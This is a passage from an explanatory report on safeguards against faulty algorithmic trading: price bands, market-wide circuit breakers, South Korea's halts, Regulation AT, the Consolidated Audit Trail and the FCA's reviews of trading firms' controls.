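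### Why the position remains

Cancelling an order withdraws an offer to trade. It doesn't undo completed trades, which are contracts with other people. RTS 7 lets an exchange cancel completed trades if the exchange's own systems malfunction, but a member's faulty program would not normally qualify. US exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices, but most of a runaway program's trades are at ordinary prices, so the firm remains bound by them.

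The only other way to get rid of a position is to trade in the opposite direction, which takes time. Suppose a program has bought 2 million shares by mistake before staff stop it. If investors usually trade 50,000 of the shares a minute, and the firm limits its own sales to 10% of that to avoid pushing the price down, then selling everything takes:

2,000,000 / (50,000 × 10%) = 400 minutes

That is most of a European trading day. At €20 a share, the position is worth €40 million at the start, and a 2% fall before the firm has sold anything would cost €800,000. The firm can sell faster, which pushes the price down, or it can pay another firm to take the shares, as Knight did when it sold most of its unwanted position to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

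Some positions also become more dangerous when the program stops. A market maker in options may need to buy and sell shares all day to limit its risk, and the program that trades the options often does this too. If staff switch it off, nobody is managing the risk. A firm therefore needs a separate way to trade and someone who knows how to use it.

### Price bands for single shares

In the US, the limit up-limit down rule prevents a share from trading at prices far from its recent average. It replaced the simpler single-stock circuit breakers of 2010, which paused trading only after a bad trade.

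The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% above and below that price for shares in large companies and the most heavily traded funds. Most other shares above $3 have a band of 10%, and cheaper shares have wider ones. The bands double for some shares in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Suppose a large company's reference price is $40, so the band runs from $38 to $42. The sequence is then:

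1. No exchange may execute a trade below $38 or above $42.
2. If the lowest sell offer on any exchange drops to $38, the share enters a limit state. Sellers would go lower, but the rule prevents them.
3. Traders have 15 seconds to clear those offers, either by buying the shares or by cancelling. If they do, trading continues.
4. If any of the offers remain, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange.
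5. The listing exchange reopens the share with an auction, which matches as many waiting orders as possible at one price. It can extend the pause if buyers and sellers are still too far apart.

The 15-second wait before a halt is meant to filter out false alarms. If one careless order uses up the buyers near the current price, others have time to step in, so a fall that lasts a fraction of a second does not stop trading.

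Because the reference price moves with the market, the bands do not stop a slow fall. When a price drops steadily, the average of the last five minutes is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago, so the share has to fall by about 2% a minute to reach a 5% band. If it fell by 1% a minute for half an hour, it would lose about a quarter of its value without a pause.

Errors in the bands can also cause pauses. On 3 June 2024, a software fault in the system that publishes them triggered false pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, normally worth more than $600,000 each, briefly traded at about $185, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

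### 24 August 2015

The first severe test of the bands came on a Monday morning, after fears about China's economy had pushed down markets around the world. Many of the shares affected were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and whose own shares investors can trade. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

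To do this they need to know what the basket is worth. When the New York Stock Exchange opened, safeguards against extreme opening prices were still keeping nearly half of the shares that funds held from trading, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Fund prices collapsed, and the bands paused trading 1,278 times. Funds accounted for about 85% of those pauses, according to an estimate that an SEC commissioner quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all of the pauses to 327 funds, which is probably an overstatement. At 85%, funds had nearly 1,100 pauses, or more than three for each of the 327.

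A safeguard for single shares made it harder to price the funds, and the pauses in the funds then kept out traders who might have corrected their prices. Missing prices were only part of the cause. A fund that tracks large companies listed on Nasdaq also swung wildly, although Nasdaq opens its shares automatically at 9:30. The SEC economists Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses occurred because trading volume jumped while the firms that usually supply liquidity pulled back. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, and frequently traded funds were less likely to.

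The market-wide halt was not triggered, because the S&P 500 fell by less than 6% that day. An investor who sold a fund at 9:40 could have lost far more than that.

The New York Stock Exchange hired McKinsey to help with its own review, *Strengthening U.S. equity*, and the exchanges then changed the bands in several steps. From 2016, a share that opened without a trade took its first reference price from the previous day's close instead of an opening quote that might be absurd. From late 2017, other exchanges had to wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share. If an auction would produce a price outside set limits, the listing exchange now delays it by five minutes and widens the limits. The SEC made the scheme permanent in April 2019, after a six-year pilot, and in February 2020 the exchanges stopped doubling the bands at the start of the day.

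### The market-wide thresholds

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% in a single day in October 1987. Under the present rules, which date from 2012, all trading in shares and share options halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies at or after 3:25 p.m. If the fall reaches 20% at any time, the market closes for the day.

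The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains that the exchanges took a long time to arrive at these numbers. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. The original thresholds were 250 and 400 points on the Dow, equal to falls of 12% and 19% in 1988. As the index rose, those point drops became smaller percentage falls. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but by that October 350 points was only a 4.54% fall.

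On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached both thresholds for halting trading. The first halt lasted 30 minutes, and the market then fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and closed early. The halts were a false alarm. SEC staff found little evidence that buyers had run out, and pointed out that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. The next year the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to halt stock trading on 6 May 2010, when the Dow lost about 9% in 13 minutes and only futures paused. The 2012 thresholds are roughly a compromise between the two earlier sets.

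### March 2020

Nobody knew how well the new thresholds worked until the pandemic reached the United States. The S&P 500 crossed the 7% line on four days within a fortnight:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

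All 9,000-plus listed shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. During a halt, most exchanges accepted new orders and cancellations and queued the orders for reopening. Prices were unusually volatile on all four days but steadied after the auctions, and the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it.

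The first half of that conclusion is weaker than the second. Prices might have settled anyway, and there was no similar market without a halt to compare with. The group was also judging rules that its own members had written and run. Still, its minute-by-minute record is good evidence that the machinery worked.

The link to the futures market was the weakest part of the halt system. CME Group did not receive the exchanges' electronic halt messages, so its staff listened on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began.

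The halts led to modest changes. From October 2020, CME Group raised its overnight limit on falls in futures from 5% to 7% and began reopening futures five minutes before shares to give traders a reference price. The thresholds for shares stayed the same. In March 2022 the SEC approved them permanently, almost ten years after it approved them as a pilot. The permanent rules also require important member firms to take part in a test every year, and after any fall of more than 5%, the exchanges must consider whether the rules need changing.

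### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trading halt could cause the fall it is supposed to interrupt. If traders expect the market to close when it is down 7%, they may sell when it is down 5%, while they still can, and their selling pushes the market down to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the prospect of a trading halt can push share prices down without anyone panicking. An optimist and a pessimist disagree about how quickly a share's payoff will grow. The optimist borrows to buy more shares, which is safe enough while the market is open because she can sell a little whenever the price drops. During a halt she cannot sell, and a large enough fall could leave her owing more than she owns, so she pays off her debt before the halt begins. The pessimist has to buy the shares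 she sells, and he pays only what he thinks they are worth.

Suppose the market halts if the share price falls to $91, and bad news leaves an optimistic trader valuing the share at $96 and a pessimistic one at $91. If the optimist has most of the money, the price without a halt rule might be $95. With the rule, the pessimist sets the price and the market halts. Traders foresee this, so the price becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold and is more likely to reach it.

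The mechanism is convincing, but the size of the effect depends on how long the market stays shut. In the basic model, a halt lasts for the rest of the day. A borrower has much less to fear from a 15-minute halt, particularly if she can trade futures for the last five minutes.

In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when the market fell 5% and an early close when it fell 7%. On the first day, the market reached the second threshold within minutes of reopening after the first halt. Three days later it did so again, and trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the scheme that night. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The two American thresholds were also close together in 1997. Today the first and second are six points apart, and the market did not reach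 the second on any of the four days when trading halted in March 2020.

Statistical evidence also comes from Taiwan, where exchange rules limited how far a share's price could move in a day. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak signs that they fell faster near the lower one. This does not fit the picture of frightened sellers very well.

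Most research on March 2020 is more favorable to halts. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents companies that operate halts, but it also published less favorable results, including wider spreads after trading resumed, as Investment Executive reported. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* likewise found wider spreads and higher volatility immediately after reopening, along with more trading and more buying of the worst-hit shares.

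The evidence suggests that a short halt with widely spaced thresholds does not attract much extra selling, though that evidence comes mostly from one fortnight. The MWCB Working Group rejected the magnet effect partly because the index kept falling after each halt, which suggested that the market was not heading for 7% in particular. That argument is poor because a magnet effect would make the first 7% happen faster but need not stop prices from falling further once real bad news arrives. The group's better example is 11 March, when the index fell 6.07%, close enough to the threshold to make a nervous trader sell, and went no lower. But that is a single day, and on 16 March the index crossed the threshold so soon after the opening that hardly anyone had time to react to it.

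### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has made the heaviest recent use of trading halts. On 6 November 2026 the country's main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% within minutes of opening, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8 pct* (2026) reported that the main market and the smaller Kosdaq had both fallen far enough for a halt on 15 October.

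South Korea's circuit breaker has thresholds at falls of 8%, 15% and 20% in the KOSPI index. The first two trigger a 20-minute halt followed by a 10-minute auction, and the third closes the market for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The index has to stay below the first threshold for a minute before trading stops.

South Korea also has a halt, known as a sidecar, that applies only to program trading. It takes effect when futures on the largest KOSPI shares move by 5% or more for one minute, and it blocks program orders in the direction of the move for five minutes. Orders from individual investors and futures trading continue. "Program trading" here mostly means computerised orders for baskets of shares, so many other algorithms can keep trading too.

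Im (2026) reports in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the exchange had used the sidecar on the KOSPI 49 times by 23 September, compared with 26 times in all of 2008. Market experts told Im that the current rules, which date from 2001, were outdated. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that on both 28 and 29 July, a sidecar in early trading failed to stop the decline and a full circuit breaker followed. Critics cited by Lee say that orders pile up during the sidecar's five minutes and then flood in, and that investors rush to trade as the market nears the threshold that triggers it.

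Those two days suggest that the sidecar is too weak to stop a broad sell-off. They do not prove that it made things worse, since it takes effect only when prices are already moving fast. Pausing one kind of computerised order made more sense when few other orders came from computers. Lee writes that the United States had a similar rule from 1988 but dropped it in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could interfere with price discovery.

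The full halts seem to have worked mechanically, but they did not change the direction of the market. The KOSPI dropped 30%, from about 6,756 before the fall of 28 July to about 4,711 before trading on 24 November. A 20-minute break gives people time to check prices and find money, but it cannot make the shares worth more.

### Where these controls stand in 2026

Firm and exchange kill switches have persisted in Europe. Article 12 of RTS 6 still applies in the EU and the UK, and supervisors have reviewed firms' compliance with RTS 6 within the past two years. Public records don't show whether use has helped the switches persist, because firms seldom announce that they have used one. US regulators never adopted a general requirement for futures trading firms to have a kill switch.

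Limit up-limit down and the US market-wide halt are also now permanent. Pauses in single shares are common, so exchanges and traders get regular practice with them. They get much less practice with market-wide halts, since the four in March 2020 seem to be the only ones since the 2012 rules took effect. The S&P 500 fell 4.36% on 5 November 2026, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026). It fell another 3.7% on 20 November, according to Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Both falls were well short of the 7% that triggers a market-wide halt.

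Yet attention to the thresholds did not depend on halts. By 2019 the exchanges' data systems were running four tests a year, and late that year SEC staff asked for a review, although the 2012 thresholds had never halted the market. Neither the novelty explanation nor the accident explanation accounts for this. The halts of March 2020 then provided the evidence that helped make the pilot permanent.

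Some halts have also been dropped after being used. China's scheme ended after four trading days because it had been triggered twice, and the American thresholds of 1997 were dropped after their first real test. South Korea's sidecar remains in force despite a year of criticism. The exchange used it again on 24 November, this time to slow a rise of more than 5%, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026).

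## Registration, source code and order records

A trading halt gives people time to check prices, but officials still have to find out who was selling and why. After the crash of 6 May 2010, the SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to publish their full findings. Regulators have since tried to make algorithmic trading easier to investigate. Some have required firms that trade this way to register, the CFTC sought access to their source code, and the SEC ordered a single database of orders. In the United States, these controls have met much more resistance than price collars and circuit breakers.

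### What Regulation AT proposed

The CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) for the futures markets in November 2015. It revised the proposal a year later and withdrew it in June 2020, so no firm ever had to comply.

Firms that hold clients' money or handle their orders must register with the CFTC. A principal trading firm has no clients, so it could trade very large volumes without registering. The 2015 proposal would have required such a firm to register if it traded by algorithm over a direct connection to an exchange. The CFTC expected the rules to cover about 420 firms, including some that had already registered. In 2016 it added a threshold of 20,000 contracts a day, averaged over six months, which cut the estimate to about 120 firms.

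A firm's average daily volume over six months is a poor guide to how much it might trade in one afternoon. The fund manager that sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts on 6 May 2010 would have averaged about 600 a day over six months if it had made no other trades. Registration would probably have covered the busiest high-frequency firms in the market that day, but not the fund manager whose contracts they were buying and reselling.

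The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) explains that the risk controls also changed between the two versions. The first version required limits at three levels: the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. The second required them at two levels, the exchange and either the firm or its broker. If each level independently missed one bad order in ten, three levels would let through one in 1,000 and two would let through one in 100. The real difference would be smaller, because a broker may copy its client's limits and so miss the same orders.

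Firms would also have had to test their algorithms before using them and after changing them, much as RTS 6 requires.

The most contentious part of the plan concerned source code, the text that programmers write to create a program. Firms would have had to keep old versions and a record of changes. The 2015 proposal would have let officials inspect the code like any other business record, while the 2016 proposal would have required the commissioners to approve each request by a vote. Neither version required a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court before complying.

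### The case against it

The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the first version and 27 on the second. In between, it held a public discussion and received 19 more, all of which expressed concern. Commenters objected to the registration of new firms and to detailed rules that treated every firm alike. Even after the CFTC dropped one level of controls, they complained that the remaining controls could overlap and that the benefits did not justify the costs.

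Source code is the most valuable thing some trading firms own. A rival that obtained it could copy the strategy or trade against it, and an agency that held code from many firms would be a tempting target for hackers. Supporters of access could reply that regulators read confidential records all the time, and that a firm under investigation can cause delay by going to court. The CFTC could already demand code by subpoena, so the dispute was about how easily officials could get it and whether they needed to suspect wrongdoing first.

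Source code is also less informative than one might expect. On 6 May 2010 the danger came from the sell program's settings and the lack of buyers, and an inspector could not have found either in the program's code. Someone reading Knight Capital's code might have noticed the broken counter in Power Peg, but only by examining a feature the firm had stopped using years before. A machine-learning model's code mostly describes how the model learns, while its decisions depend on numbers it has learned from data.

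Code is more useful for proving intent. If a program contains an instruction to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can trade against them, its owner will struggle to claim the cancellations were accidental. But an investigator who suspects this can usually subpoena the code. The opponents therefore had a good case on source code, but a weaker one against registration, since a firm can give its name and submit to inspection without revealing how its programs work.

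### The withdrawal and the replacement

On 25 June 2020 the Commission voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT, with Chairman Heath Tarbert and Commissioners Brian Quintenz and Dawn Stump in favour and Commissioners Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz against.

Besides dropping the text, the majority used the notice to "specifically reject" requiring firms without clients to register because of how they trade, access to source code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of required risk controls. A later Commission could change its mind, but it would have to start again with a new proposal. The agency's 2026 forum on autonomous agents suggests that it is still interested in automated traders.

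Tarbert objected that Regulation AT assumed automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading. He had a point, since a person can also send a disastrous order electronically, as Citigroup's trader did two years later. But a faulty program can repeat its mistake hundreds of times a second. The Commission attributed its decision to the feedback it received, and its notice gives no figures for how often automated and manual orders go wrong.

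He also argued that a list of controls written in 2015 would soon be out of date, because futures volumes had risen by more than 50% and computers had become far more powerful. This argument is stronger against detailed technical settings than against basic limits. The EU has required price collars and maximum order sizes since 2018, and they still work in much the same way.

In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted its Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which apply to exchanges rather than trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading, run risk controls on all electronic orders, and notify the CFTC of any significant disruption. Tarbert's examples of disruptions included a flood of messages, a mistyped order and the sudden disappearance of a market maker. The exchange can choose its own methods as long as they are reasonable.

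Behnam complained that the principles required exchanges to do little they were not already doing. Tarbert's statement gives this some support, because he wrote that exchanges had already developed rules and controls that fitted the principles. He saw this as evidence that exchanges had the knowledge and the incentive to manage the risk.

The principles have the advantage of covering orders from people as well as programs, and an exchange can update its controls faster than an agency can rewrite a rule. But the principles don't give the CFTC a list of the firms that trade by algorithm, and the duty to notify applies only after something has gone wrong.

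### Licences, identifiers and exams

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act, which took effect in May 2013, required firms that used high-frequency techniques on German markets to hold a licence from BaFin, the country's financial supervisor, even if they traded only their own money. BaFin could also demand a description of a firm's strategies and the limits on its systems. MiFID II introduced similar requirements across the EU in 2018.

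A supervisor can ask a firm to describe its programs, as a compromise between seeing nothing and seeing the source code. A description is quicker to read than the code and less useful to a thief. But a firm can describe only what it believes its programs do. Knight Capital would have left out Power Peg, old code that it did not know was still dangerous.

MiFID II also requires a firm to give each of its algorithms a code, which it must not reuse for another. When the firm reports a trade, it identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. Suppose model M17 decides to sell a share and execution algorithm X4 chooses when and where. If the share price collapses, the supervisor can pick out all of X4's trades and ask the firm about that algorithm.

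Each firm invents its own codes. If ten firms rent the same software, their reports may contain ten different codes, and a supervisor cannot tell from the codes that one faulty product generated all the orders. The codes' precision also depends on what each firm counts as one algorithm, so ESMA's 2026 definition of a trading strategy could make them more useful.

In the United States, FINRA registers people instead of trading programs. Since January 2017, employees of member firms have had to pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, or if they supervise this work from day to day. FINRA therefore knows whom to hold responsible, and the firm keeps its code secret. An exam also costs less than a new reporting system.

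The SEC has a separate scheme for large traders, whatever technology they use. Anyone whose trades in listed shares and options reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must identify themselves to the SEC. The SEC assigns them a number, which they give to their brokers. Because one day's trading is enough, this test would cover an occasional large seller that Regulation AT's six-month average would have missed.

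| | US futures | US shares and options | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the algorithm | No registration just for trading by algorithm | Large traders identify themselves; developers of share-trading algorithms register with FINRA | High-frequency firms need a licence |
| How it works | Source code by subpoena | Inspection of brokers' records | Description of strategies, limits and controls on request |
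| What it did | Exchanges' records | CAT | Order records and trade reports with algorithm identifiers |

### Following an order through CAT

Before the Consolidated Audit Trail, US investigators relied heavily on "blue sheets", questionnaires named after the colour of their paper. An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s and is still in use. It covers only completed trades, so investigators cannot use it to find a trader who places large orders and then cancels them. Some markets also had their own audit trails, but the SEC said combining them was slow and prone to error.

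CAT covers the whole life of an order. Brokers and exchanges report when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or trade it. Each report contains identifiers that connect it to the reports before and after it, in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". A simplified case works like this:

1. A fund asks Broker A to sell 10,000 shares, and Broker A reports the order.
2. Broker A passes 4,000 of the shares to Broker B. Both report the transfer with the same reference.
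3. Broker B sends an order for 1,000 of those shares to an exchange, and both report that too.
4. The exchange reports that 600 shares traded and that Broker B cancelled the other 400.
5. FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, matches the references and gives the linked reports one identifier.

Suppose a share falls by 12% in two minutes. An investigator can retrieve all the orders in that share, put them in time order and group them by customer. The records might show that one customer made 40% of the sales. They might also show that most of the waiting buyers had cancelled 30 seconds earlier, which would suggest a different cause. CME Group and the regulators disagreed over these two explanations in 2010.

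The accuracy of firms' clocks limits how precise a reconstruction can be. The SEC's latest proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). If one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, their records can reverse the order of two events that happened almost a tenth of a second apart. That is a long time in automated trading, since the E-Mini's last plunge on 6 May took only about half a second.

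A bigger limitation is that CAT does not cover futures. If the events of 6 May happened again, CAT would record the collapse in shares in detail, but not the orders from the program selling E-Minis. Investigators would still have to get those from the futures exchange and combine the two datasets.

### Taking out the names

The original plan for CAT included customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. In March 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, full dates of birth and individuals' account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of Americans. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they had already collected.

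CAT still gives each customer a code that is the same at every broker. A broker's software scrambles the customer's tax number before sending it, and the same number always produces the same code. An investigator can therefore see that one customer sold through five brokers, but has to ask a broker for the customer's name.

This seems a reasonable trade for studying market crashes. Investigators mostly need to know which orders came from the same customer, and they need only a few customers' names. The extra step will slow some cases, particularly those involving many brokers. The loss of company names is greater, since the name of a hedge fund behind a burst of selling would be useful immediately and would reveal much less about anybody's private life than a person's name would.

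CAT drew serious privacy objections. The president of the American Securities Association, which represents smaller brokers and investment firms, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". SEC Chairman Paul Atkins had earlier criticised it as a step into "mass surveillance", according to Global Relay. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control* (Randall, 2026) reports that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data then strengthened the case for removing investors' details.

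Some risks remain after names are removed. A tax number has nine digits, so anyone who obtained the complete scrambling method could try all billion possible values and match the codes to people. Removing names protects trading firms much less than it protects households, because a thief could study the firms' strategies from the orders alone.

### Why CAT cost so much

In 2016 the SEC estimated that CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' initial 2025 budget for it was more than $248 million. Atkins said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

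Much of the increase came from the growth in trading. The SEC release gives the 2016 plan's forecast as 58 billion records on each of 252 trading days, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The actual number of events was 109 trillion in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 volume was more than ten times the forecast, while the budget was about four and a half times the estimate. The cost per billion records therefore fell from a planned $3,800 or so to about $1,600.

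Whether $248 million is too much depends on the comparison. US share trading now averages more than 10 billion shares a day, so the cost would be about a hundredth of a cent per share even if options traders paid none of it. The $248 million excludes what brokers spend preparing their reports. The charge is still small for investors as a group, but it is noticeable to the exchanges and brokers that receive the bills.

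In 2025 the American Securities Association persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down the SEC's order on how to divide the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC issued a new funding order on 16 March 2026, and the association challenged CAT's funding again that month.

The SEC and the exchanges have cut back the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In September 2025 the SEC relaxed several requirements, including the one that CAT link orders to the public record of prices and quotes. Investigators who need both must now match them themselves. Global Relay reports that reductions took about $92 million off the original 2025 budget, and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million. In December 2025 the exchanges' joint company proposed changes that would save another $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. More cuts followed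 in March 2026.

### The plan to rescind Rule 613

In April 2026 the SEC asked for public comment on almost every aspect of CAT, including its purpose, funding and security. It also asked whether to eliminate the system, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*.

Abolishing the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would have left investigators worse off than they were in 2012. FINRA retired its own audit trail of share orders in September 2021, once CAT was reliable enough to replace it, so CAT is now the only source that gives US regulators order-level data across markets. Without it, they would have only the electronic blue sheets and whatever they could collect from individual exchanges.

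The SEC chose to restructure CAT instead. In August, Atkins told the exchanges that he wanted to rescind Rule 613 but keep using the existing infrastructure and reporting specifications (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). He wrote that the common theme of hundreds of comments was that the SEC should take more responsibility for managing and funding the project.

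On 20 November 2026, the SEC formally proposed replacing Rule 613, which makes the exchanges and FINRA build and run CAT together. Under the new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose. The SEC would own the system, and Congress would pay for it. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and Atkins thinks the transition will probably not finish until late 2027. Rule 613 remains in force for now.

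Rescinding Rule 613 would end the exchanges' duty to run the database but not the duty to report orders, so it is much less drastic than it sounds. Randall writes that the plan would cut annual costs by more than $100 million. Saving that much from a $156 million budget would be hard while collecting nearly the same data, so the figure may include cuts the SEC has already made.

Many of the firms that pay for CAT like the idea. Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe were among those that supported funding from Congress, Legis1 reports. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for large US brokers and banks, welcomed the proposal. SIFMA had already urged the SEC to take direct control of CAT and pay its full cost, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*. Nasdaq and Cboe also want equal access to the data, which they use to supervise their members' trading.

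The SEC sets the requirements for CAT and the industry pays for it, so each can blame the other when the bill grows. If CAT were moved into the SEC's budget, the agency would have a clearer reason to control costs, because it would have to choose between the database and its other work. At $156 million, CAT would take about 7% of the SEC's recent budget of a little over $2 billion.

Congress might not fund CAT once the SEC takes it over. A rule requires the exchanges to keep CAT running, whereas Congress decides the SEC's budget every year. Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure the funding before it takes over, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). This is good advice, because if a future Congress cut the budget, CAT could decline without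 anyone voting to abolish it.

The industry may also save less than it hopes if Congress gives the SEC more money for CAT. The SEC recovers its annual budget through a small fee on sales of shares, known as a Section 31 fee. A larger budget would normally raise the fee, and exchanges and brokers would pass much of it on to investors.

### Faded novelty or organised opposition

The industry attacked Regulation AT as soon as the CFTC published it, which suggests that fading novelty was not the main reason the plan failed. Fading novelty would have reduced officials' interest gradually, as automated trading became familiar. Familiarity may still have helped the opponents. Tarbert pointed out that 96% of futures trading was already electronic, and it is hard to single out a practice as unusually dangerous when nearly everyone depends on it.

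Delay probably helped them too. The SEC ordered CAT two years after the 2010 crash, while the CFTC took more than five years to propose Regulation AT. This fits Coffee's argument that organised interests wait for public anger to fade. By 2020 the commissioners had received 100 comment letters, and few members of the public could have known the plan existed.

Cost and opposition explain more of the pattern. Unlike a price collar, an order record does little to protect the firm's own money and mostly helps other people find out what the firm did. CAT's cost also grows with the number of orders, whereas a size limit costs about the same however many a program sends. CAT therefore became more expensive as automated trading became more common.

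Cost explains only part of the opposition to these rules. Keeping old versions of source code is cheap, and FINRA had recommended it in 2015 without a comparable fight. Firms objected to Regulation AT because they feared losing control of their secrets. Much of the hostility to CAT came from people who did not want the government to hold records of their investments.

Algorithmic trading is as familiar in Europe as in the United States, and the EU still requires licences for high-frequency firms and identifiers for algorithms. In the United States, FINRA still registers developers, but the CFTC rejected registration and access to code. Faded novelty cannot easily explain why some controls remain in force while others were rejected. Differences in cost, secrecy and political organisation can explain this, but there are too few cases to tell which mattered most.

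Regulation AT was never adopted. Regulators have weakened CAT by removing customers' details and relaxing some requirements. Most of the firms calling for change wanted someone else to run and pay for CAT, and the SEC's proposal would give them that while keeping nearly all the order data.

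## How closely supervisors still check

US regulators can use CAT to see the orders behind a crash, but someone still has to examine the firms that sent them. Inspections, penalties and staff numbers give some idea of how much of this checking happens, though supervisors publish only patchy data on all three.

### Ten trading firms in 2025

For its August 2025 review, the FCA picked ten principal trading firms that varied in size and in how they used algorithms. It started with documents that RTS 6 already requires, mainly each firm's latest annual self-assessment and validation report. FCA staff checked whether the self-assessment covered every part of RTS 6, how good it was, and what evidence supported its conclusions. They then requested data and met the firms to look into particular areas.

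This method costs little and exposes gaps in a firm's reasoning, but it would probably miss a forgotten fault like Knight Capital's.

Pre-trade controls were the strongest area. All ten firms had adequate ones, and most adjusted them to the type of algorithm and asset. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly.

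Ten firms are too few to draw confident conclusions about the rest of the industry. If one firm in ten had inadequate pre-trade controls, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time.

Testing varied more from firm to firm. Most firms did the required conformance tests, and some did many more than the exchange required. Firms released new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that they watched closely. But some simulations were crude or covered few market conditions. Firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some did not properly understand how the suppliers had developed the software.

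Record keeping also varied. Most firms had a complete inventory of their algorithms, but some inventories didn't list who could operate each one. Some firms tested their algorithms without a written policy on testing. This is better than having a policy but not testing, but a supervisor can't easily confirm the testing, and the firm may lose the procedure when the people who know it leave.

Compliance staff at some firms knew enough to question developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market, but at others they knew too little to challenge anyone and took little part in important decisions. Some firms had also not invested enough in surveillance for market abuse to keep up with their trading, and at some firms, a few employees had to handle a very large number of alerts.

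The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. It also required two of them to attest, or formally confirm, that they had made the promised improvements, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom of information request. In that September 2025 reply, the FCA said it had made no further data requests since finishing the review. It had published the review only weeks earlier, so this is not evidence of neglect.

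### What had changed since 2018

The FCA published its first review on 12 February 2018, according to FIA (2018), a futures trade association. MiFID II had taken effect less than six weeks earlier. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) draws on several earlier reviews of firms, including interviews with traders, researchers and software developers.

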